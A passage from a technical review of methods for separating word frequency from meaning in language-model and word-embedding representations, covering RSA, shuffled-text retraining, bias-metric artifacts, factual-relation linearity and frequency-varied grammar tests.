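A simpler approach is to repeat RSA among words of similar frequency. Schiekiera and colleagues did this with eight chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 common English nouns. For each noun, they gave the model the other nouns in groups of up to 16, and the model chose the two most closely related to it from each group. Two nouns counted as similar if the model tended to choose the same words for both. On average, these similarities had a correlation of 0.43 with those between the model's inner vectors.

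Next, they divided the nouns into thirds by log frequency and used only pairs of nouns from the same third. The correlation was 0.37 for the rarest third, 0.44 for the middle third and 0.47 for the most common. Differences in frequency between the thirds therefore can't explain the overall agreement. But the study compares each model's vectors with the model's own choices, so it doesn't show that the vectors match human judgments of meaning.

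Frequency still varies within each third. If a noun's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the most common noun in the top third is more than 1,600 times as frequent as the least common one. The ratio is about 2 in the middle third and about 1.5 in the bottom third. The results for the lower two thirds are therefore stronger evidence against a frequency explanation than the 0.47 for the top third.

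Schiekiera and colleagues link the increase to more reliable estimates of the models' choices for common words. Every noun went through the same number of trials, so the greater reliability can't come from the models making more choices about common words. The increase could also occur because the vectors of common words are less noisy, which is how *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* explains the closer agreement between models on those words.

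That study also uses subsets to check whether an apparent effect of frequency has another cause. Rare words tend to consist of more tokens, and the most common words are mostly function words. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with only words that are single tokens in every model, and again with only nouns. Models still agreed more on common words in both cases. Papadimitriou and Prince could also restrict their analysis to nouns, to test whether common words settle sooner even without function words. Common nouns may still differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being more concrete or having more meanings.

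### Predicting the vectors from several features

RSA reduces each pair of vectors to a single distance. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, instead predict the vectors themselves from several properties at once, with what they call an encoding probe. The researchers train a regression on all the features, then remove one set of features and train it again. The contribution of that set is

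(unexplained variance without the set) − (unexplained variance with all sets)

The study tested BERT and several speech models. One feature set described grammar, including part of speech and position in the sentence. Another represented each word by its fastText vector. Removing either set made the predictions worse, and removing the word vectors worsened them more. Grammar therefore contributes something that word identity, as captured by fastText, does not.

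Word frequency was not among the features, and the fastText vectors may carry some of it. Log frequency could easily be added as a separate set, but the results would need careful interpretation, as the worked example shows. There, frequency and meaning together explain 17.3% of the variance in the model's distances. Removing meaning lowers that figure by 1.3 percentage points, and removing frequency lowers it by 8.3. Either property can explain the other 7.7 points, so they are credited to neither.

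The size of a feature set also affects how much it appears to contribute. When Shen and colleagues compressed the fastText vectors from 100 numbers to 25, their contribution to predicting one speech model fell to 57% of its original size. With ten numbers, it fell to 29%. A comparison between log frequency, a single number, and a 100-number description of meaning would therefore favor meaning. The researchers also shuffled a feature set instead of removing it and got nearly the same results. This rules out an effect of having fewer inputs, but it doesn't make a small set comparable with a large one.

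*No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares regression with representational similarity analysis (RSA). Each method was used to test whether nine measures of frequency or nine ratings of emotional qualities better explained how quickly people recognize 4,026 words. Both methods favored frequency.

In simulations where the correct answer was known, neither regression nor RSA was always better. When the response was a simple weighted sum of the features, regression picked the correct feature set 94.2% of the time and one version of RSA 91.6%. Making the irrelevant features strongly correlated with each other lowered RSA's success rate to 76.1% but barely affected regression. When the response was an S-shaped function of the distances between words, the same version of RSA was correct 99.0% of the time and regression 95.9%, but a version of RSA with a different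 distance measure was correct only 83.4% of the time. A study that relies on RSA should therefore report whether its result holds with other distance measures, as Papadimitriou and Prince did for their tests of meaning.

### Adjustment compared with matching

Adjusting for frequency depends on assuming the right curve. In RSA, an error in that curve matters much less if researchers can find well-matched control words. A good match makes the frequency distances within a group about the same as those between groups, so meaning and frequency are almost uncorrelated and the adjustment has little bias left to remove.

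Adjustment and matching disagree most when the groups hardly overlap in frequency. In the four-word example, adjustment gives a partial correlation of 0.98, while matching gives no result because the emotion word has no matching control. Giving no result is more accurate, because emotion can't be separated from frequency in these words.

Matched and adjusted results can also disagree when both are correct. In the study of chat models, agreement with meaning was stronger for common words. When that is true and a caliper drops most of the rare targets, the matched result will be higher than an adjusted result for the whole vocabulary. A researcher can check whether a poorly fitting curve caused the disagreement by repeating the adjustment with a more flexible one. If the adjusted result moves toward the matched one, the original curve was probably wrong. If it doesn't, separate results for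 each frequency band will show whether the effect changes with frequency.

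## Word vectors retrained on shuffled text

A shuffled-text control keeps word frequency and removes meaning, whereas matching and statistical adjustment are meant to remove frequency from a comparison. The researcher puts the words of the training text in random order, trains a new model on the result with the same settings, and repeats the original measurement. "Joy" occurs exactly as often as before, but its neighbors are now random words, so the new model can't learn what it means, and any effect that appears in this model can't come from meaning.

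The control is most practical for static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, because an ordinary computer can train them in hours or days. Skip-gram, a version of word2vec, adjusts the vectors so that each word's vector can be used to predict the words near it. GloVe counts how often each pair of words occurs close together and fits vectors to the logarithms of those counts. Both methods learn only from which words occur near each other, which shuffling randomizes.

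If "the" makes up 5% of a text, it will make up about 5% of every word's neighbors after shuffling. A model can therefore still learn how common each word is, but little else. This is the case described earlier, in which context is useless and the output vectors line up by log-probability.

A researcher could apply the control to the emotion probe from the opening example, which was 90% accurate. If a new probe does nearly as well on vectors from shuffled text, frequency is enough to produce the result. If its accuracy falls to 50%, the original result depended on the words' contexts. The researcher would still need suitable control words to rule out grammar or topic.

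### Three laws of semantic change

An early case comes from research on how word meanings change. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) trained separate vectors for each decade in six collections of historical text in four languages. They rotated each decade's vectors to line up with the next decade's, then measured how much a word had changed by the cosine distance between its two vectors (1 minus their cosine similarity). "Broadcast", for example, moved away from "scatter" and "seed" and toward "radio".

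Hamilton and colleagues proposed that frequent words change meaning more slowly (the law of conformity) and that words with more meanings change faster than equally frequent words with fewer (the law of innovation). Haim Dubossarsky and colleagues had proposed in 2015 that words typical of their category, as "robin" is of birds, change less than others (the law of prototypicality).

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested all three laws on five-word sequences from English fiction published between 1900 and 1999. For their main control, they shuffled the sequences among the decades, which preserved each word's context but gave each artificial decade text from the whole century. Since no word could have changed its meaning between two such decades, any measured change had to be noise.

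Frequent words seemed to change less in the control too. The correlation between frequency and measured change was −0.748 with the real decades and −0.747 with the shuffled decades. The table shows how much of the variance in measured change the proposed causes explained. The compressed vectors have 300 numbers per word, as in the original studies. The uncompressed vectors have one number for each possible neighboring word, which measures how much more often the two words occur together than their frequencies predict.

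| Predictors | Compressed, real decades | Compressed, shuffled decades | Uncompressed, real decades | Uncompressed, shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 67% | 56% | 8% | 0% |
| Frequency and number of meanings | 68% | 60% | 9% | 4% |
| Frequency and prototypicality | 65% | 60% | 2% | 0% |

The effect described by the law of conformity shrank the most. Frequency explained 67% of the variance when the decades were real, only 11 percentage points more than in the shuffled text, where nothing had changed. With uncompressed vectors, which had almost no spurious frequency effect, the estimated real effect was about 8%.

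With the real decades, adding the number of meanings to frequency raised the explained variance by just one point, so the law of innovation had little support beyond the effect of frequency. The law may not be entirely spurious, because in the uncompressed vectors, words with more meanings changed more with the real decades (a coefficient of 0.49) and less with the shuffled ones (−0.52). However, such coefficients are unreliable because the number of meanings is closely tied to frequency. For prototypicality, the real decades explained five points more variance than the control, and Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that the effect exists but is much weaker than their own group had reported. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey of the field, still treated the existence of such laws as an open question.

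Sampling noise explains why rare words appear to change. Suppose "bread" always has either "butter" or "knife" next to it, with equal probability, and a researcher represents it by how many times it appears with each. If "bread" occurs once per decade, its vector is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the average cosine distance between two decades is 0.50. With two occurrences per decade the average falls to 0.27, and with four to 0.17, although the word's use never changes. Dubossarsky and colleagues prove that for vectors of length 1, this average distance equals the variance of the vector between samples. This variance comes from small samples and falls with frequency, whereas the spread of BERT's vectors rises with frequency.

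Compression brings back a frequency effect that is mostly absent from the uncompressed vectors. In a second control, the team drew 30 samples from books published in 1999 alone. The correlation between word frequency and apparent change was −0.915 for raw counts, −0.295 for the uncompressed vectors and −0.793 for the compressed vectors. Compression distorts the vectors of rare words more than those of common ones.

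### Rare names and unpleasant words

Tests for social bias have a similar problem. The word embedding association test (WEAT) checks whether a group's names are closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. For any word *w*, it computes

s(w) = average cosine of *w* with White names − average cosine of *w* with Black names

and then subtracts the sum of these values over the unpleasant words from their sum over the pleasant words. Suppose a pleasant word has an average cosine of 0.30 with White names and 0.25 with Black names, and an unpleasant word has 0.20 and 0.22. The values are 0.05 and −0.02, and the score is 0.07. A positive score indicates bias against Black people.

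In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) applied this test to 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They first trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets from all the areas together. For each area, they continued training this model on 500,000 local tweets and computed a WEAT score. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the scores.

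The team compared these scores with five other measures of racial attitudes or conditions in each area. Implicit bias came from a reaction-time test, explicit bias from people's ratings of how warmly they felt toward each group, and racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action from surveys of white residents. The fifth measure was residential segregation. The table gives standardized regression coefficients, with asterisks marking statistical significance at the 5% level. The standard controls were region, poverty, education, population size and density, and the share of rural households.

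| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

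WEAT scores predicted implicit bias almost as well with the standard controls as without them, but no coefficient was significant after van Loon and colleagues controlled for the share of names in the tweets that were Black. They attribute this to two known tendencies. Pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, and word vectors place words of similar frequency close together. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare in the tweets, so their vectors end up closer to those of unpleasant words even if nobody writes anything negative about Black people.

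The negative coefficients also suggest that the scores were flawed. Tweets from areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment scored as less biased, the opposite of what a valid measure should show.

The regressions by Van Loon and colleagues cannot establish their claim that the bias in the WEAT scores is "a complete methodological artifact". With 214 areas, each coefficient has a standard error of at least about 0.07, so a value of 0.06 is compatible with no relationship or with a modest one. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 under all three sets of controls. Controlling for name frequency may also remove part of a real association, because name frequency reflects how many Black people live in an area, which could affect attitudes.

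### Gender bias in shuffled Wikipedia

Shuffling the text avoids this uncertainty because it removes all real bias from the contexts. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues did this with the English Wikipedia (about 1.7 billion words after cleaning) in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023). They measured a word's gender bias as its average cosine with eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", minus its average cosine with eight male words, such as "he" and "son". They computed this for vectors trained on the original text and on five shuffled copies.

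On the shuffled text, the male bias of words grew with their frequency for both skip-gram and GloVe. The effect was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences (a Zipf value of 3.8), which include many everyday words. With GloVe, rare words also had a female bias. A likely reason is that "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million times. If vectors group words by frequency, the most common words will be closer to "he" than to "she".

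The team also tried a measure that uses no vectors:

log [P(word near a female word) / P(word near a male word)]

After shuffling, a word is equally likely to occur near any other word, so the two probabilities should be about the same however common the word is. The measure had no clear relationship with frequency, although it had a slight male bias throughout.

A companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), checked whether the problem depends on the training settings. The researchers trained skip-gram, GloVe and fastText on shuffled text with 78 combinations of settings, and similarity depended on frequency in every case.

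They also varied frequency in real text, by deleting random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred only 10,000 times, while "she" still occurred over three million times. The remaining sentences were unchanged, so "he" kept its typical contexts. With GloVe, "war" and "battle" now scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" tended to look male. With fastText, every word had a female score once "he" was rare enough. Unlike the shuffled text, this experiment shows that frequency can reverse a result even when the vectors also contain real information about meaning.

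Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing male and female words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents before training to balance the frequencies. The names in WEAT would also need to have their frequencies balanced.

### Local dimension and random points with the same covariance

Researchers also use the geometry of word vectors as evidence about how language organizes meaning. *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry* (Quigley, 2026) tests such claims in two stages. The first checks whether a geometric measurement differs from that of random points. The second uses shuffled text to test whether the difference comes from the words' contexts.

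The random points come from a bell-curve distribution with the same mean and covariance as the word vectors, so they have about the same center, spread in each direction and correlations between positions, but no clusters or other finer structure. Quigley calls this a covariance-matched null. For the main analysis, Quigley took 2,000 words spread evenly over ten frequency bands, scaled every vector to length 1, and compared the words with ten sets of random points scaled the same way.

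Local dimension measures how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance. On a flat sheet of points, doubling the distance from a point gives about 4 times as many neighbors. In three dimensions it gives 8 times as many, and in ten dimensions 1,024 times. Quigley estimates this from the distances *r* between a word and its 20 nearest neighbors:

local dimension = 1 / average of log(r₂₀ / rⱼ)

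where *j* runs from 1 to 19 and the result is then averaged over all words. In a space with many dimensions, almost all of the neighbors are about as far away as the twentieth, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is high. An estimate of 27 means that the twentieth neighbor is typically about 4% farther away than the others, and an estimate of 61 means about 1.7%.

A published set of GloVe vectors had an estimated local dimension of 25.9, compared with 60.6 for its random points, and Google's word2vec vectors had 27.2, compared with 71.3. These estimates are not literal counts of dimensions, since the random points fill all 300 dimensions of the space but have estimates of only 61 to 71. Still, the gap between the word vectors and the random points is far larger than the variation between sets of random points. Near any given word, the other words lie in fewer directions than the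 overall spread of the vectors would suggest.

Frequency could have caused this gap, and the published models can't be retrained. Quigley therefore trained skip-gram and GloVe on the first 500 million words and punctuation marks of the English Wikipedia, and again on three shuffled copies. Each of the eight models got its own random points for comparison. The surviving share of the effect is

share = (shuffled model − its random points) / (original model − its random points)

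averaged over the three shuffles. For skip-gram, the original model had a local dimension of 27.2 and its random points 61.0, a difference of −33.8. The shuffled models averaged 71.1 and their random points 75.6, a difference of −4.6 before rounding. The share is 4.6/33.8, or 13%.

| Measure | Skip-gram, original text | Skip-gram, shuffled text | Share | GloVe, original text | GloVe, shuffled text | Share |
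|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension | −33.8 | −4.6 | 13% | −21.6 | +4.0 | −19% |
| Correlation dimension | −7.3 | −9.4 | 129% | −3.7 | −4.4 | 119% |
| Ollivier–Ricci curvature | +0.101 | +0.092 | 91% | +0.043 | −0.037 | −87% |

All differences in the table are relative to each model's own random points. A negative share means that shuffling reversed the direction of the difference. At most 13% of the deficit in local dimension remains after shuffling, so the rest depends on which words occur together.

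The correlation dimension also measures how quickly the number of neighbors grows, but over much larger distances, up to the median distance between two words. Its whole deficit remains when the vectors are retrained on shuffled text. Researchers who used only this measure could therefore mistake an effect of word frequency for an effect of meaning.

The result for local dimension depends on scaling the vectors to length 1. Without scaling, 73% of skip-gram's deficit remains in vectors retrained on shuffled text, while GloVe's share is still negative. Scaling makes sense for vectors that researchers compare by cosine, which ignores length, but a claim about unscaled skip-gram vectors would have much weaker support.

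### The same curvature from different neighborhoods

Ollivier–Ricci curvature measures how much the neighborhoods of two nearby words overlap. Quigley links each word to its 15 nearest neighbors and imagines a pile of sand spread over each neighborhood, with half of it on the word itself. For two linked words,

curvature = 1 − (average distance needed to move one pile onto the other) / (distance between the words)

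If the words are 1 unit apart and the sand has to move 0.85 units on average, the curvature is 0.15. The more neighbors the words share, the less the sand has to move and the higher the curvature.

Skip-gram trained on the original text had an average curvature of 0.158, compared with 0.057 for its random points. The shuffled models averaged 0.175, compared with 0.082 for their random points. The excess over random points was 91% as large after shuffling, which might suggest that frequency causes nearly all of it.

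However, the neighborhoods overlap for different reasons. In the shuffled models, a few words, or hubs, are neighbors of very many others. The best-connected of the 2,000 words had links to about 900 others on average, compared with 74 in the original model. Any two words that have the same hub as a neighbor share part of their neighborhoods. The original model has no such hubs, and its overlap is spread across the whole vocabulary.

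Quigley therefore leaves the source of skip-gram's curvature undetermined. The shuffled models have high curvature without meaningful contexts, so high curvature alone is not evidence of meaning. But their curvature comes from hubs that the original model lacks, so frequency may not be what raises the curvature in the original. The surviving share relies on the effects of frequency and context being additive, but here removing the contexts seems to have created a new effect.

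This can happen because frequency is all that a model can learn from shuffled text, so it may shape the vectors more strongly than when the model can also learn from context. Valentini and colleagues saw this in their vectors, which grouped words by frequency more strongly after shuffling.

GloVe is an even clearer case. In shuffled text, the expected number of times two words occur together is proportional to the product of their frequencies, so

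log(count of words *i* and *j* together) ≈ log fᵢ + log fⱼ + constant

and GloVe has nothing to fit except frequency. Its vectors collapsed. By a measure of how many directions carry substantial variance, they had about 11 effective dimensions, compared with 96 for the original model. Because the random points copy this collapse, they too have heavily overlapping neighborhoods, and their curvature of 0.156 is higher than the 0.118 of the shuffled vectors. The negative share suggests that GloVe's original curvature does come from contexts, but Quigley treats this only as a bound because the two models have such different baselines.

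### How far the results extend

Quigley's retraining used one part of one corpus, with one original model for each method and three shuffled copies. The published GloVe vectors were trained on 220 billion tokens, about 440 times as much text, so the conclusions apply to them only by analogy. Quigley also shuffled words within blocks of 100 million tokens rather than across the whole text, so a word that occurs mainly in one block keeps some association with other words from that block.

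Training is also partly random, and a single original model cannot show how much results vary between runs. *Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that two word2vec runs on the English Wikipedia agreed on only eight of the ten nearest neighbors of "momentum". Such variation matters more for small differences. It is unlikely to explain the result for local dimension, where the original model was 44 points lower than the three shuffled skip-gram models, which had a standard deviation of about 1.

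Static vectors also lack the layers of a modern language model. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, which has these layers, on shuffled text, then trained each one further on standard tests of language understanding. Average accuracy fell by 3.3 points when they shuffled words only within sentences, and by 18 points when they drew words at random from the whole corpus.

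Shuffling words within sentences leaves "doctor" and "hospital" in the same sentence, so a model can still learn that they are related. An effect that remains after this milder shuffle may therefore come from meaning. Even shuffling across the whole corpus kept some meaningful combinations, because the team treated multi-word names as single units.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) used a more selective control to study how well a small GPT-2 model's inner vectors predict brain activity in people reading sentences. Parra trained the model on simple children's stories, then retrained it on altered versions of them. One version replaced each content word with a random word of the same part of speech, drawn in proportion to its frequency. This kept word frequencies and sentence patterns but removed the associations between content words. A second version shuffled the words within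 each sentence, and a third did both.

The average correlation with brain activity was 0.107 for the original stories, 0.103 with shuffled sentences, 0.100 with replaced words and 0.096 with both changes. Neither change alone caused a statistically detectable drop, so most of the score doesn't seem to depend on which content words occur together. But Parra trained only three models per version, which is too few to rule out a small effect. The drop of 0.011 with both changes could also matter, because training on the stories raised the score by only 0.057 over an untrained model in the main experiment, which averaged over more layers.

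Computing time is the main obstacle to running this control on larger models. Valentini and colleagues trained their gender-bias vectors on a desktop computer, where skip-gram took about two hours per pass through the text and GloVe took about 50 hours in total. Sinha and colleagues trained three models for each version of the text, and each model needed 64 graphics processors for up to 72 hours. They used the base version of RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters, while many current models have thousands of times more. Outside researchers can't run the control at all on models whose developers don't publish the training text.

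A researcher studying a large model can still use shuffled text to check the word lists. In the emotion example, the researcher would train skip-gram on a shuffled sample of ordinary text and test whether a probe can separate the emotion nouns from their matched controls. If the probe does better than chance on words it wasn't trained on, the lists still differ in frequency in a way the probe can detect from the vectors, and the researcher should improve the match before probing the large model. If it doesn't, the match has passed this check, but the large model may encode frequency differently.

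## Factual relations and grammar tests in which frequency is a cause

For some questions, frequency is part of the explanation. A model may represent a fact well because its training text repeats the fact often. Researchers use matching, adjustment and shuffled text to control for frequency as a nuisance variable, but a researcher who matched on frequency in this case would miss the explanation.

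### When a factual relation becomes linear

A relation such as "capital of" links subjects ("France") to objects ("Paris"). Language models represent some relations linearly, which means that one matrix *W* and one offset *b* turn the vector of almost any subject into roughly the vector from which the model predicts the object:

object vector ≈ W × subject vector + b

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why this works for some relations and not for others. They studied 24 factual relations in two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), an open model from 2021. For each relation, they estimated *W* from eight examples by measuring how small changes to the subject's vector at a middle layer affect the model's final vector.

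Merullo and colleagues measure linearity by causality, the share of edits made with *W* that change the model's output as intended. For example, they use *W* to edit the vector for "Miles Davis" so that the model should output "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument. A relation with causality above 0.9 counts as nearly linear. An alternative measure, faithfulness, is the share of subjects for which *W* and *b* give the same answer as the model. The researchers trusted it less because a half-trained model that gives the same answer for nearly every subject is easy to imitate.

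They then counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, across about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text. Causality correlated with this count at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the object's. Average causality passed 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it did not matter whether a relation reached that count early or late in training. Larger models seem to need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish this.

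A model can also state facts correctly without representing them linearly. Given five examples, OLMo-7B names a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score for this relation is only 44%. Each star and its constellation occur together about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate frequency from linearity, which could help when a developer doesn't publish the training text. Their estimates of how often an object occurs were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. That is too rough for matching words, because a factor of ten is a whole Zipf point. The estimates also varied with the example used. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 from "Prince William" and 131 from "Prince Harry".

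A newer study, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker role for co-occurrence. It tested OLMo 3 7B and measured faithfulness instead of causality. Faithfulness correlated with co-occurrence at 0.46, with object frequency at 0.57 and with subject frequency at 0.14. With only a few dozen relations, the gap between 0.46 and 0.57 could easily be due to chance. The choice of measure may also favor object frequency. When asked where 91 people studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of them, so a map that always produced this common word would be 59% faithful.

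Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor of faithfulness in the subject's vector. They put each name before the neutral phrase "is known for" and measured how highly a readout of the name's vector ranked the answer the model would later give. This score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across 28 relations. Co-occurrence could still play a role, since the readout may rank an answer highly because the name and the answer often appear together.

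### Retraining with facts removed or added

These correlations can't establish that co-occurrence makes a relation linear. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because retraining the models on altered text would have cost too much. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on whether models learn facts at all. They identified facts that OLMo 2 models had learned during a stretch of early training. They then replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both the subject and the object of one of these facts, and repeated the training.

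Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives a relation's most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object eliminated the learning. Moving documents that mentioned both into an earlier stretch helped the models learn the facts sooner. Co-occurrence is therefore a cause of fact learning, but not the only one.

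Even this experiment doesn't fully separate co-occurrence from word frequency, because removing a document that mentions both "France" and "Paris" also makes each name rarer. A comparison run could remove the same number of mentions of each name from documents that contain only one of them. The study also measured accuracy rather than linearity, which may respond differently.

### Words that match in frequency but not in co-occurrence

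Pointwise mutual information, which measured a word's fit to its context in the metaphor section, also separates the two kinds of frequency. For words *i* and *j* it is

PMI = log [P(i and j together) / (P(i) × P(j))]

Suppose a corpus contains a million short passages, and each of two words appears in 1,000 of them. By chance, they would appear together in one passage on average. Using base-10 logarithms, their PMI is 2 if they actually appear together in 100 passages and 0 if they appear together in one. Optimal assignment on log-probability would treat the two words as a perfect match in either case, because it uses only their individual counts of 1,000.

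Matching the frequencies of individual words doesn't control for how often they occur together, which matters most when a study is about pairs of words. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents the capital relation could compare real pairs, such as France–Paris and Italy–Rome, with swapped pairs, such as France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Both sets contain the same words, so their word frequencies match exactly. But the words in the real pairs occur together far more often, and a probe could separate the two sets by strength of association without any information about capitals. Australia–Sydney is a better control for Australia–Canberra because its words probably occur together at least as often, but Sydney isn't the capital.

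### How co-occurrence produces a circle of months

In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this circle to co-occurrence counts in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. In Wikipedia, the rate at which two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, this relative rate is about the same for January and February as for July and August.

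A smaller example with four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Suppose the PMI is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighboring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Methods such as word2vec look for vectors whose dot products approximate these values, and the following vectors reproduce them exactly:

| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (1, 0, 1) |
| Spring | (0, 1, 1) |
| Summer | (−1, 0, 1) |
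| Autumn | (0, −1, 1) |

The third number is the same for every season, and the first two place the seasons in order around a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result and find the predicted shape in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model.

They also tested whether the circle needs any direct information about which months occur together. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months meet, but they actually edited the table of counts, setting every pair of months to the level expected by chance. This has an advantage over deleting sentences, which would also have made the months themselves rarer. Word vectors with 1,000 numbers each, built from the edited table, still arranged the months in a circle in the correct order. (The analysis left out "May" when finding the circle, because the word is also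 a verb.)

The circle remains because other words also carry information about the calendar. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The table covers 25,000 words and has 625 million entries, of which the researchers changed only 144. Vectors with 1,000 numbers can't reproduce every entry, so they capture the patterns that many words share, including the seasons. When Karkada and colleagues built vectors from only the months and ten seasonal words, the circle still appeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

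### What "meaning beyond frequency" can mean

These word vectors come entirely from counts, yet they contain the order of the months. "Meaning beyond frequency" must therefore mean information beyond how common each word is by itself, not beyond counts of any kind. PMI separates individual frequencies from co-occurrences by dividing out the frequencies of the two words, and shuffling the text does so by keeping the individual frequencies and destroying the co-occurrences.

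A frequency-matched control set removes differences in how common the words are but leaves differences in which words they occur with. Researchers studying emotion nouns usually want this, because a model learns what the words mean largely from differences in co-occurrence. "Joy" and "muffin" may be equally common, but "joy" occurs with "grief" and "tears" while "muffin" occurs with "coffee". Controls that also matched the emotion nouns in all their co-occurrences would have to be emotion nouns themselves.

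Some of what models learn about words also goes beyond pairwise counts. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examines how models trained on speech to children connect words with tokens that describe the surroundings. In transformers, the strength of these connections at first followed how often the word and the matching token occurred together, but later improvements departed from those counts. To show such learning, a study must control for co-occurrence as well as word frequency.

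### Grammar tests at three levels of frequency

Researchers can also vary frequency on purpose. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) does this with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests of English grammar. Each test consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

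White and Arase rebuilt every test at three frequency levels, with 1,000 pairs per level. The nouns, verbs and adjectives have Zipf values of 3.5 to 5.5 at the common level, 2.4 to 3.2 at the rare level and 1.2 to 2.2 at the very rare level. They left names and function words such as "the" unchanged. The table gives average percent accuracy on the 67 tests.

| Model | Common | Rare | Very rare |
|---|---|---|---|
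| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3 | 77.2 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1 | 78.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3 | 76.9 | 75.7 |

Rare words made the sentences far less probable, but average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Both sentences in a pair contain similarly rare words, so most of the drop in probability cancels out.

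The average change is small, but it combines large increases and large decreases. The next table compares very rare words with common ones for six of the models. It also includes a second scoring method, in which the model is asked whether each sentence is grammatically acceptable and answers yes or no.

| What the test requires | Sentence probability: accuracy with common words | Change with very rare words | Yes/no question: accuracy with common words | Change with very rare words |
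|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the noun that "himself" or "herself" refers to | 65.3% | −9.9 | 90.5% | −17.9 |
| Knowing which verbs can be passive | 79.9% | −14.1 | 91.4% | −15.1 |
| Knowing which verbs can drop their object | 66.6% | −1.6 | 87.0% | −14.4 |
| Handling a clause with a missing subject | 94.2% | +0.8 | 80.2% | +6.3 |
| Making a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause | 65.5% | +9.1 | 82.3% | +5.0 |

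The tests that became harder require information about particular words. To rank "Splicers weren't readjusted" above "Splicers weren't flounced", a model must have learned that "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" normally doesn't. Its training data contain few examples from which to learn this about rare verbs.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) gives causal evidence that models learn restrictions on how verbs are used from repetition. A speaker who keeps hearing "explain the problem to me" learns to avoid "explain me the problem", which linguists call statistical preemption. Fine-tuning a model on more examples of the conventional form strengthened this effect. The relevant frequency is how often a verb appears in a particular construction, which can differ between two equally common verbs.

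The agreement test probably became easier because rare words remove misleading associations. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" can lead a model to favor the wrong verb. The very rare version puts "zombis" before the verb, and "zombis have" is an unfamiliar sequence. The word endings and the auxiliary "has" still provide the information the model needs.

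### Checking what else changed with frequency

Changing a word's frequency can also change how many tokens it is split into. The sentences with very rare words have almost the same number of words as the common ones, but they average 14.0 tokens instead of 9.7. White and Arase therefore paired common and very rare items within each test whose average token counts differed by at most one. Accuracy still fell by 2.4 points in the matched items, compared with 1.5 in the full set. Token count can't explain the decline, but the matched items are too selective to estimate its size reliably.

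Rare words also tend to appear in less familiar combinations. White and Arase looked up grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The corpus contained no instances of 18% of these combinations at the common level and 86% at the very rare level. Among items from the same test and frequency level, accuracy was 78.0% for the quarter with the most familiar combinations and 75.8% for the quarter with the least familiar. The effect of co-occurrence is therefore much smaller than the changes in individual tests.

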